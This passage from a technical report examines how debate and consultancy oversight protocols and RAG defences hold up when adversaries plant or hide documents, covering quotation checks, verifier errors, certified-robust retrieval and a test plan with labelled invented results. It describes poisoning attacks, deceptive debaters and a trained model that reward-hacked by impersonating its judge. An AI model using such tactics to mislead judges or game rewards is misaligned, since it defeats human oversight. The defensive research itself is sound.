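| Opening the source | The rest of the document agrees with the quotation | May fail, if the page looks unreliable | Passes, but the judge may notice that the study was small |
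| Refusing outside citations | The argument works without documents | Excluded | Excluded, along with the other 19 studies |

None of these checks tells the judge what both debaters left out.

### Matching a quotation

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used software to match quotations against the story, as Michael and colleagues did, and told judges to trust only the quotations that matched. This check takes very little computation and catches invented quotations, but a match shows only that the words appear in the story, not that they are true. If a character tells a lie, a debater can quote it word for word and the software will mark the quotation as verified.

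When an accurate quotation misleads, it is usually because it was taken out of context. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found no other kind of misrepresentation in answers made up of direct quotations. In one example, an answer about India's constitution quoted a sentence saying that the right to property is not a fundamental right, but the source had listed that sentence as an option in a multiple-choice question.

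Matching quotations also adds little when the judge can already see the text. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues ran debates about whether a model's answer contained an error, and gave the judge both the answer and the original instructions. In their cooperative format, where debaters defend opposing answers but accept each other's valid points, removing the quotation check changed the average F2 score (which weights recall more heavily than precision) from 86.20 to 86.15. In competitive debates, dishonest debaters often misinterpreted the task's requirements, which quotation matching can't detect.

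Even establishing that a cited work exists can be hard on the open web. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that an automatic citation checker agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The checker could not tell a work that doesn't exist from one its databases didn't cover, or judge whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers therefore had a language model with web search re-examine the 31,980 citations that the checker had called fabricated or unverifiable. They did not recheck the citations it had called real, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but failed on this collection. A protocol designer should probably audit the citations a checker accepts at least as carefully as those it rejects, because an adversary wants bad sources to be accepted.

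### Asking whether the text supports the statement

A judge can also use a verifier model to check whether a document supports what a debater said about it. This can expose a debater who misdescribes a source, but not a planted page that plainly states the debater's false claim.

Verifiers also make mistakes with sound evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims, using small collections in which the right evidence was easy to find. Their simplest system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of these. It gave no verdict on 15, and on the other 18 it reached a verdict but the system's automatic consistency rules overrode it.

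One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read a sentence saying that the holiday honours them and correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

A judge who receives that answer can't tell whether the evidence is missing or the verifier mishandled it. In a debate, the judge could then discount a good citation from the honest side. The judge would be better off seeing the passage and the verifier's reasoning as well as its verdict.

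### When a judge can ask only a few questions

Debate theory suggests that a judge should need very few checks, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether debates between real language models work this way. In *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, Maiorino reports experiments with judges that can make only a few checks.

The series began with a 2026 pilot of 106 questions about three fictional worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of the relevant world and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of that model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not read the description, but could ask a checking model whether the description supported a statement. The checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

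The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 queries, which covers 39.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

For the larger judge, two queries raised the number of dishonest wins from 6 to 30. With 20 queries, the dishonest side lost all 39 debates. This is weak evidence of a full recovery, because a side with a true win rate of 5% would still lose all 39 about 14% of the time.

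The pilot's original explanation had two parts. Sometimes the checker wrongly rejected a true statement by the honest debater, which made the rest of that debater's case look false. At other times it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the whole argument. The larger judge seemed more prone to the first problem and the smaller judge to the second.

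An audit then found two serious bugs. The software had recorded every "not addressed" reply as "no", and it had garbled almost all of the judges' queries. The team withdrew its conclusions about the causes and reran the experiment. The table shows how much a few queries raised judges' error rates in each run.

| Run | Rise in error, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Pilot, with the bugs | 7.2 (4.6 to 10.2) |
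| Same debates, bugs fixed | 3.4 (1.3 to 5.9) |
| New debates, two queries | 3.9 (2.2 to 5.7) |
| New debates judged again by two models, one query | 3.8 (1.8 to 5.8) |
| New worlds, seven mostly stronger judges, one query | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.1) |

After the corrections, the effect was about half as large, and the recovery with more queries did not reappear when the team judged the pilot debates again. In the final run of 1,070 questions, judges erred on 4.3% of questions with no queries, 5.1% with one and 4.3% with six. The team tried to block queries that simply asked for the answer, but about one in ten of the queries that got through broke or possibly broke this rule. If those queries had changed the verdict in just 0.25% of sessions, even this small effect could disappear.

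Wrong answers from the checker can't explain all of the harm. After fixing the bugs, the team added extra turns that contained no information, and these alone raised the error rate by 1.6 points. Showing the same questions and answers to a fresh judge in a neutral table removed much of the harm, although a later run gave a less clear result. A designer could easily try this arrangement, with one model asking the questions and another giving the verdict.

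It is still plausible that irrelevant confirmations mislead judges, even though the pilot no longer supports this. In the medicine debate, the dishonest side might say that a particular study found no fainting, and the checker would correctly confirm it. The confirmation should barely change the judge's view, because the study exists whichever side is right.

### When an adversary controls what the checker reads

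In all these runs the checker read a correct description, so its mistakes were accidental. An adversary who could change the checker's source would probably do more harm, but none of these runs tested that. The bugs roughly doubled the effect of the queries even though nobody chose which statements they would affect, whereas an adversary could target the facts that the honest debater most needs.

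Suppose the honest side's case depends on five facts, and the adversary has made the checker's source contradict one of them. A judge who checks one fact at random will see the false contradiction 20% of the time, while a judge who checks all five will always see it. If the judge rejects the case over a single contradiction, more checking makes the attack more reliable. And if the dishonest debater knows which fact the adversary targeted, it can dispute that fact, and a judge with only one query will probably use it to check that fact.

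Hiding documents could have a similar effect. If the checker can't find the 14 positive studies, it should answer "not addressed" when the judge asks whether any study reports fainting. A system that recorded this as "no", as the pilot's software did, would make missing evidence look like a refutation. The checker should keep the two answers separate and show the passage behind every "no", so the honest debater can challenge it.

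### Opening the source

The last experiment Maiorino describes also gave some judges the full description of the fictional world. Those who read it alongside the debate got 2.4% of questions wrong, versus 4.3% for judges with only the debate and no queries. Judges who read the description without the debate got 0.6% wrong. So if a judge can read and understand everything relevant, a designer should test whether the debate helps at all.

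A judge who can read only some of the documents has to choose which to open, and the debaters' citations will influence that choice. Elasky and colleagues found a similar problem in their puzzle experiments. In 89% to 100% of the cases where judges approved a wrong solution, they had accepted the proposed rule and worked through the proposer's examples, but had not checked the rule against the unsolved grid.

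A judge who opens only the cited studies could make the same mistake, because the debater may have described each one accurately. If the judge instead opened five of the 20 genuine studies at random, most of the five would usually report fainting. The judge could do this only if someone had compiled a list of the relevant studies and no adversary had altered the list.

### Refusing outside citations

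A judge can avoid planted documents altogether by refusing to accept outside sources. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a rule close to this when they trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. The training worked as follows:

1. The model, playing Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, criticises it in a limited number of words (between 50 and 150, depending on the run).
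3. A weaker judge model, which does not change during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest, apart from penalties for breaking the format or word limits.

Nobody could search the web, use a calculator or run code. The judge's instructions let Alice use standard definitions and well-known undergraduate facts without proof. But if she relied on an advanced theorem, a paper, a blog post or a competition solution without fully proving the result, the judge had to mark her solution incorrect. The judge decided what counted as advanced. The instructions also warned that Alice might cite results that don't exist.

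The researchers also trained Alice without Bob as her critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included commentary in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. With debate, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, compared with a peak of 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers.

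The gain of two points is small, but the stability could matter more. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. The result depended on limiting Bob's word count. In early runs without a limit, he won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, which the judge tended to favour.

The citation rule can't explain the difference, because the judge had the same rule with and without Bob. The researchers report no run without the rule, so its own effect is unknown. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, Bob routinely invented quotations despite the rule, and the judge was easily swayed. Checking his quotations against the problem and Alice's solution would probably have caught many of the invented ones.

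Refusing citations works in mathematics because a proof can contain everything the judge needs. The rule will reject some correct solutions that use a real advanced theorem, but Alice can often prove the theorem or find another method. But nobody can work out from definitions whether a medicine causes fainting. Without the studies, the judge would have only the debaters' claims, as in the debates about supersonic aircraft that Carro and colleagues ran without documents.

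A designer could still apply the rule to the reasoning that connects the evidence to the answer. A debater who claims that most studies report fainting would have to list all 20 and count the ones that do, instead of citing a review. The judge could then check the count, but would still have to trust the studies and the search that found them.

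## Protecting the pool and the way documents are combined

Besides letting the judge check sources, a designer can control what enters the pool, how participants search it, and how a system combines the results. The table covers the first two. Most of these controls let someone exclude documents, and an adversary who gained that power could use it to hide evidence.

| Control | What it prevents | Cost in coverage and freshness | Who can exclude documents |
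|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | Planting documents after the snapshot date | Misses everything published later | Whoever chooses the date and makes the copy |
| Records of origin | Altering files or adding unregistered ones | Misses genuine documents until someone registers them | Whoever keeps the register |
| Approved source list | Planting documents on unapproved sites | Misses many new, small and specialist sources | Whoever writes the list |
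| Separate searches for each side | A single search misleading both debaters | Some evidence may reach only one side | Each search service, for the side that uses it |
| Shared search log | Concealing a document after retrieving it | None, though the log takes time to read | Nobody new, unless someone can edit the log |

### Snapshots and records of origin

A fixed snapshot is a copy of the pool that nobody changes once a debate begins. An adversary who learns the question later can't plant a page about it, and the judge can reopen exactly the page that a debater quoted. But a snapshot preserves errors too. Carlini and colleagues showed that bad Wikipedia edits can remain in a snapshot after they have been corrected on the live site. Copying only versions that had already stood for a month would give volunteers time to revert vandalism, but the pool would then always be a month behind.

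A record of origin shows where a document came from and whether anyone has altered it. One common tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one character changes. The operator keeps a manifest, a list of the hashes of all admitted files, and the system ignores any file whose hash isn't on it.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a manifest of registered documents on an assistant for UK building regulations that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning it answered from retrieved documents. With five planted passages per question and no defence, the assistant gave the adversary's value instead of the correct one on 33 of 150 questions. Withholding the text of unregistered documents caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean evidence, although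 the result passed that test by only 0.36 points and a variant of the set-up lost 32 points. Configurations that also checked each answer against its cited evidence refused 69–80% of the questions under attack and lost up to 74 points of accuracy on clean evidence.

A manifest can't distinguish a planted document from a genuine new one. This matters for building regulations, which change by amendment. When He planted fabricated amendment notices, the assistant repeated them in all 18 answers.

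He also left a genuine amendment off the manifest to see how much the filter would reduce accuracy. Accuracy barely changed, but only because the filter failed to keep the amendment's text from the model. The assistant had built a graph of the terms in the regulations and how they relate, with descriptions that carried no record of origin. For 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured, the amendment's wording reached the model through those descriptions, and planted text got through the same way. An operator should therefore reject unregistered documents before indexing them, and any summary or graph should keep the origin records of its source documents.

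### Lists of approved sources

With an approved list of sites, the operator doesn't have to judge every page. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a list of 1,397 domains for Japanese fact-checking. The researchers fixed the list before searching and relied on outside bodies to vet the sites, namely the registry that issues government, university and company addresses, the newspaper publishers' association, the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and the editors of Japanese Wikipedia. A site qualified through Wikipedia if pages on politics, incidents, disasters or elections cited it at least twice.

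These bodies check different things. The registry confirms that a company exists, not that its website is accurate. Someone who expected such a list to be used could in principle get a site onto it by citing the site twice on Wikipedia.

Approving a whole domain also approves any pages that ordinary users can write there. If the owner lets the registration lapse, an adversary could buy the domain while it is still on the approved list, as Carlini and colleagues described for training data.

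Some systems give each source a trust score that changes with its record. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that legitimate new sources start with little history, while a compromised source can keep a high score until enough evidence against it accumulates. If the scores depend on the system's own judgments, its mistakes can also compound. Wrongly flagging a genuine document lowers the source's score, which makes the filter stricter on the next document from that source.

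### Curated sources against the open web

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, compared the two approaches for an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from a curated collection of about 670 expert-written articles and once by searching the web. Five experts reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged curated sources far less often, and only for being out of date.

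The model often declined to answer from the curated articles because they dated from 2011 to 2013 and didn't cover the question. It answered more questions with web search, but neither the fluency of an answer nor how well it fitted the question showed whether its sources were sound.

The web search instructions included a list of trusted domains, but the system did not enforce it. Adding the list raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to only 21%. This result and the finding that warnings barely helped search agents both suggest that designers should enforce such a list in the search tool instead of putting it in the prompt. Even with the list, the system never cited RUV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

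A single doctoral student had built the fact-checking site that supplied the list, so one person's classification influenced which sources a public service would prefer. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of letting a public body restrict sources and suggest that users could choose which domains a query may draw on.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found a much larger benefit from curation. They tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without documents, standard models had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Curated summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised scores by 233% on average, and the highest score reached 0.90. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini models did worse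 with it.

These gains overstate what curation can do for a new claim. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the matching summary was among the top six results 98% of the time, so the models mostly had to find an answer and copy it. The Japanese list excludes fact-checking sites for this reason. PolitiFact's verdicts also served as the correct answers, so any errors or bias in them would not show up in the scores. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, for which no curated verdict would exist yet.

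They also found that the GPT search models mostly cited reliable sources that leaned left. They couldn't tell whether the lean came from the models, the search system or the available sources. Anyone who writes a list of approved sources for political questions will face the same dispute about political lean.

For the medicine, a designer could begin with a register of clinical trials and let either debater propose additions. Showing the judge every rejected proposal and the reason for rejecting it would make it harder for whoever runs the register to hide evidence.

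### Separate searches and a shared log

The case for separate searches and shared logs is theoretical, and the figures here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose one study would settle a debate, and each debater's search has a 60% chance of finding it. If the debaters use the same service and similar queries, they will usually both find it or both miss it. If their searches are independent, at least one finds it 84% of the time. But a dishonest debater who finds the study won't show it, so without shared logs the judge still sees it only when the honest debater finds it, 60% of the time.

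A shared search log would close this gap. It would record every query and result, and both debaters and the judge could read it. If the dishonest debater retrieved the study, its opponent could quote it. The judge could also verify what each side had found, as the buyer can in Milgrom's model.

A dishonest debater could respond by avoiding queries that might return unwelcome documents, so the judge could require both sides to run a few set queries. If every search service withholds a document, it still won't appear in any log.

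Sharing results also spreads planted documents. If each debater's search independently has a 30% chance of returning a planted page, both debaters see it 9% of the time without a shared log and 51% of the time with one, because either search then exposes both. Sharing is probably still worthwhile in judged debate, where the honest side can attack a page it knows about. Agents that only answer and vote would do better to keep their results separate.

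The log should stay closed until both sides have made their opening statements. Otherwise one side's results could influence the other's first search.

### Reading each passage separately

Some planted passages will still get through. If a model reads all the results in one prompt, a single planted passage can affect how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, avoids this by isolating passages and then aggregating the answers. MADAM-RAG also reads documents separately, but in RobustRAG the readers never see each other's answers and a fixed rule limits how much each one can contribute. One version, which suits short answers, works as follows:

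1. The system retrieves ten passages and divides them into groups, by default with one passage in each.
2. A model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know".
3. The system extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't increase its count.
4. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers. In the short-answer tests, with ten usable answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two.
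5. The model answers the question again using only the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages.

For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, a vote is enough. Suppose a model reads ten passages about the medicine separately. Seven support "yes, it causes fainting", one supports "no", and two support neither. If an adversary replaces two of the supporting passages with false denials, "yes" still wins by five to three. Replacing three produces a four-to-four tie. Each replacement takes a vote from "yes" and gives one to "no", so a lead of *L* votes is safe against *t* replacements if *L* is greater than 2*t*.

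Planted passages may instead push out the lowest-ranked results. If the two neutral passages ranked last, two planted denials would replace them and make the vote seven to three. Xiang and colleagues cover this kind of attack in their main RobustRAG results, and separately analyse attacks in which the adversary chooses which passages to replace.

### What the certificate promises

A certificate proves that the system will answer a particular test question correctly whatever the adversary writes in up to *t* passages, even if the adversary knows the question, the model and the defence. For a vote, the tester removes the *t* lowest-ranked genuine passages and checks that the correct answer still leads by more than *t*. For the keyword method, the tester works out every set of keywords that could survive, runs the model on each, and certifies the question only if every answer is correct.

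RobustRAG, using the small model Mistral-7B, had a certified accuracy of 38% on 100 short-answer questions about recent news when one passage out of ten was corrupted. Its certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 71%. On clean evidence, it answered 71% of the short-answer questions correctly, compared with 69% for the same model without a defence, which had no certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and RobustRAG did much better against the attacks the researchers tried. When they planted a false passage, it answered 72% of the short-answer questions correctly, compared with 16% for the undefended system. But its certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupted.

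The certificate can't be applied to individual answers in live use, because calculating it requires the clean passages and the correct answer. But a judge can make a similar check on a simple vote. If the winner leads by more than 2*t* votes, undoing any *t* replacements would not change the result. For example, if two passages in a seven-to-one vote were planted, restoring the originals would leave the same winner. That winner could still be wrong if the genuine passages are wrong.

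RobustRAG loses more performance on longer answers because reducing them to keywords discards much of their content. On a biography-writing task with GPT-4o-mini, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 61 out of 100 for RobustRAG and 81 for an undefended system. Reading each passage separately is also unsuitable for questions that require facts from several passages, and voting gives a small study the same weight as a large trial.

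### PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel

Two methods from 2026 choose passages by comparing vectors instead of counting words in answers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three and turns each group into a vector. It then finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups, selects the group at its centre, and gives the model a weighted average of that group's passage vectors.

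PRA-RAG needs most of the groups to be free of planted text. One planted passage leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers just one. (The paper calls this a 20% poisoning rate because 20% of eight rounds down to one.)

PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far planted text can move the system's choice in vector space, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In a test on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) with Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) with Vicuna-7B. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so the limit for Vicuna-7B would allow a shift to unrelated text. The conclusion that the selected group is clean also depends on the assumption that groups containing planted text lie apart from clean ones.

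*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, to measure how each passage changes the representation of the question. The system subtracts the average change across passages, then favours passages whose remaining change is close to the centre of the group and to its nearest neighbours. It keeps at most five passages out of ten. Quan, Gao and colleagues prove that the system removes every planted passage if planted passages are a minority, genuine ones form a tight enough cluster, and the gap between the two groups is large enough. They also assume that the adversary has no access to the encoder.

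Each team compared its method with RobustRAG. The table shows results for Mistral-7B with one planted passage among eight for PRA-RAG and among ten for RAGSentinel. Attack success here is the share of questions on which the system gave the adversary's wrong answer.

| Newer method | Questions | RobustRAG: accuracy, attack success | Newer method: accuracy, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA-RAG | Natural Questions | 66%, 9% | 62%, 1% |
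| PRA-RAG | MS MARCO | 66%, 12% | 63%, 1% |
| PRA-RAG | HotpotQA | 56%, 24% | 37%, 3% |
| RAGSentinel | Natural Questions | 69%, 11% | 63%, 4% |
| RAGSentinel | MS MARCO | 87%, 3% | 77%, 5% |
| RAGSentinel | HotpotQA | 57%, 30% | 63%, 9% |

The newer method reduced attack success in five of the six comparisons, but it also answered fewer questions correctly in five. Measuring only attack success would hide this drop in accuracy. On HotpotQA, PRA-RAG gave the adversary's answer only 3% of the time, but it gave the right answer only 37% of the time.

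The results also depend on the model. With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG was more accurate than RobustRAG on all three question sets. With Llama-3.1-8B, RAGSentinel reduced accuracy on clean evidence by 7 to 15 points compared with no defence. Both new methods ran at least about three times faster than RobustRAG.

Quan and colleagues also tested adversaries who knew how RAGSentinel worked but couldn't query its encoder. Attack success rose only slightly, for instance from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. They recommend using RAGSentinel as one layer alongside controls on what enters the pool.

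### When planted passages are not a minority

All three methods and the GLAD filter assume that corrupted passages are a limited minority. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that a layered defence cut attack success from 79% to 1% against an adversary who did not adapt to it. That defence also recovers the right answer only while planted passages are a minority of the results. RAGSentinel began to give the adversary's answer more often than the correct one when about four of its ten passages were planted. Xiang and colleagues argue that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person who had only those passages could not answer reliably.

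They consider this realistic for web search because an adversary is unlikely to capture most of a trusted search engine's top results. That may hold for popular subjects, but it is less convincing for obscure ones, given how cheaply Liu, Hong and colleagues bought coverage of an invented topic. If a question has only two genuine sources, three planted pages are a majority. An adversary who controls the ranking can take all the top results, however many genuine sources exist.

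Shen and colleagues use the ranking as evidence. Their system, ReliabilityRAG, gets an answer from each document separately, marks pairs of answers that contradict each other, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are all consistent. If two sets are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. If at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted, the set it keeps very likely contains none of them, provided there are enough documents and the contradiction checker is sufficiently accurate.

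With GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG answered 76% of the news questions correctly on clean evidence. An instruction planted in the lowest-ranked of ten documents made no difference, but one in the top-ranked document reduced accuracy to 70%. An adversary who controlled the top-ranked document would win the four-to-four tie over the medicine. Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, give rank no weight because an adversary can manipulate it. A designer should use rank to break ties only if the threat model gives a good reason to trust the ranking.

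Copies are a further problem because a vote counts five pages by one author as five sources. Giving each publisher one vote would help, but an adversary can post on several sites.

A protocol designed for up to *t* corrupted sources needs at least 2*t* + 1 relevant ones for the genuine sources to be a majority. In the sample threat model for the medicine, an adversary could affect at least five documents. Even at that minimum, the protocol would need 11 relevant sources, so ten results would not be enough. If a search can't find that many, the protocol should return "not enough information" instead of counting votes.

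### When the minority is right

Defences that suppress a lone planted passage will also suppress a lone correct one. Suppose a new trial finds that a medicine causes fainting, while nine older pages repeat the manufacturer's statement that it does not. A majority vote among these documents would reject the trial's finding. An adversary could cause this error without planting anything, by hiding other studies that agree with the trial.

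*Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes a system whose instructions explicitly classify evidence as insufficient if all the supporting evidence comes from one document. A manufacturer could use this rule to keep a side effect from being confirmed.

Filtering can also hide genuine disagreement when the majority is right. Suppose a search returns seven genuine studies that report fainting and three that do not. RAGSentinel would keep at most five, and the three that do not report fainting might be the furthest from the centre. The judge would then see five studies that report fainting and no sign that the search had found any with a different result.

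In a judged debate, the filter could mark suspicious documents instead of deleting them, and either debater could argue for keeping one. The debater defending the new trial could then point out that the nine older pages all repeat a single statement from the manufacturer.

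## Testing a protocol before relying on it

The experiments described so far used different questions, judges and attacks, so we can't tell from their results whether a particular protocol is good enough for a particular use. Anyone deciding whether to approve a protocol needs to test it with their own judge, search tool and kind of question. The plan below tests three protocols (a single verifier, consultancy and judged debate) on four versions of the evidence pool, for a total of 12 combinations.

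### Three protocols and four pools

The questions need known answers that the judge doesn't already know. "Yes" should be right for half of them, because otherwise a judge that always gave the more common answer would score well. Each protocol then answers the same questions from each pool:

- **Clean:** genuine documents only.
- **Key documents missing:** the tester removes the documents that best support the right answer, such as most of the 14 positive studies of the medicine.
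- **Planted documents visible to all:** the tester adds false documents, up to the number in the threat model, and any participant's search can return them.
- **Planted documents visible to one side:** only one participant's search can return them.

When only one side's search is contaminated, a debate needs two runs per question. The same debater has the contaminated search in both, but defends the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. In consultancy, the adviser's search is contaminated and the judge's is clean. A single verifier has no other side, so the tester can repeat the previous run instead. Any difference between the two runs must be due to chance, so the repeat is a null test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that pairs a null test with positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect.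 A suitable positive control here would be to give the verifier only false documents. If its accuracy doesn't fall, the documents probably aren't reaching it.

The clean and attacked runs should differ only in the documents. MADBench keeps the task, model settings, random seed and number of rounds the same in both.

The test should also use the same judge as the deployed protocol. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in one of their programming experiments with a larger model, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better in consultancy but about the same in debate.

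### Four measures

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Calibration is how well the judge's confidence matches that accuracy. The tester can measure it with the Brier score and by checking how often very confident verdicts are right. Carro and colleagues found that people's highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than their other verdicts, but those debates included no planted documents. A protocol that acts only on confident verdicts depends on this also being true when an adversary plants documents.

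The attack success rate, as MADBench defines it, is:

ASR = (questions right when clean but wrong under attack) / (questions right when clean)

The attack success rate leaves out questions that the protocol already got wrong, because the attack didn't cause those errors. This makes the rate misleading when accuracy without the attack is low. Suppose an attack lowers one protocol's accuracy from 90% to 63% and another's from 55% to 44%, with no wrong answers becoming right. Their attack success rates are 30% and 20%, so the second looks more robust even though it is much less accurate both with and without the attack.

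Chance also inflates the attack success rate. If a judge guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, about half of the answers it got right in the clean run will be wrong in the next run, giving an attack success rate of about 50% even if the attack did nothing. Running the judge on the clean pool twice measures this effect.

Comparing attack success rates from different studies is harder still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if both are valid measurements of the same quantity. For example, some studies give an attacker one attempt, while others score the best of many. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

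The fourth measure is the agent score difference, which Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose as a test of whether a protocol rewards honesty:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the same AI has argued for that in a separate run. The two need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A score of zero means that the AI does as well arguing for the wrong answer as for the right one, and a negative score means that it does better arguing for the wrong one.

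A protocol can look accurate without providing any oversight. One example is a protocol in which an adviser picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. In an informal trial on school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this protocol would look accurate with that model as the adviser. Its agent score difference would be zero (log 1 − log 1), because the judge would be certain of whichever answer the adviser gave.

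The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives a probability of zero, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend a version based on the Brier score. It simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which runs from −2 to 2. On 100 school maths problems, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a judge with no help scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater is honest, so the agent score difference adds nothing to an ordinary measure of the judge's performance. It becomes informative when only one debater's search is contaminated, because the debaters are then no longer interchangeable. For a single verifier, the tester can use the probabilities the verifier gives to the two answers.

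### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, using the conventional 5% significance level. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of questions per condition if the two conditions use unrelated questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The terms in the second bracket are the variances of a right-or-wrong score at each accuracy, and 0.1 is the size of the fall. Detecting a fall of five points instead of ten would take about 1,090 questions.

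This plan uses the same questions in both conditions, which usually reduces the number of questions needed. If the attack turned 15% of answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 150 questions would be enough. The tester can't know those percentages in advance, so 290 is a safer target.

The plan takes 17 sessions per question, including the double runs for consultancy and one-sided debate, and 13 of the 17 need a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues paid people up to $5 to judge one debate. At $5 per session, human judges for 290 questions would cost about $19,000, plus fees and the cost of replacing anyone who failed the attention checks.

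Questions that share documents need more care, because one planted page could mislead the judge on all of them. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the margin of error on one reading test. Restoring the original margin would take nine times as many questions, so it is better to give each question its own documents where possible.

The plan also involves nine comparisons between clean and altered evidence. If the attacks had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one looked significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is free software that corrects for this with Holm's method, which requires the smallest of the nine p-values to be below 0.05/9. Keeping an 80% chance of detection at that stricter level takes about 480 questions per condition. Naming one main comparison before the test starts would need fewer questions,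 and the obvious choice is debate with clean evidence against debate with planted documents visible to all.

A protocol may lose accuracy under attack even if the measured fall isn't statistically significant. If it scored 80% both with and without adversarial evidence, on separate sets of 290 questions, the 95% confidence interval would still extend to a fall of about 6.5 points. The tester should decide beforehand how large a fall is acceptable, and approve the protocol only if the whole confidence interval is below that limit.

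### An invented set of results

All the figures in this subsection are invented. The table shows judge accuracy on 290 yes-or-no questions, with the Brier version of the agent score difference in brackets.

| Protocol | Clean | Key documents missing | Planted, visible to all | Planted, visible to one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verifier | 77% (0.96) | 59% (0.32) | 43% (−0.24) | 44% (−0.20), repeat run |
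| Consultancy | 66% (0.48) | 53% (0.08) | 47% (−0.08) | 58% (0.28) |
| Judged debate | 82% (1.12) | 65% (0.48) | 58% (0.24) | 79% if the wrong side sees them, 67% if the honest side does (0.78) |

A hurried team might run only the debate in which the wrong side sees the planted documents, since those documents support its case. Debate then looks almost immune, because accuracy falls only from 82% to 79% and the attack success rate is 10%, barely above the 8% that the team gets by running the clean debates twice.

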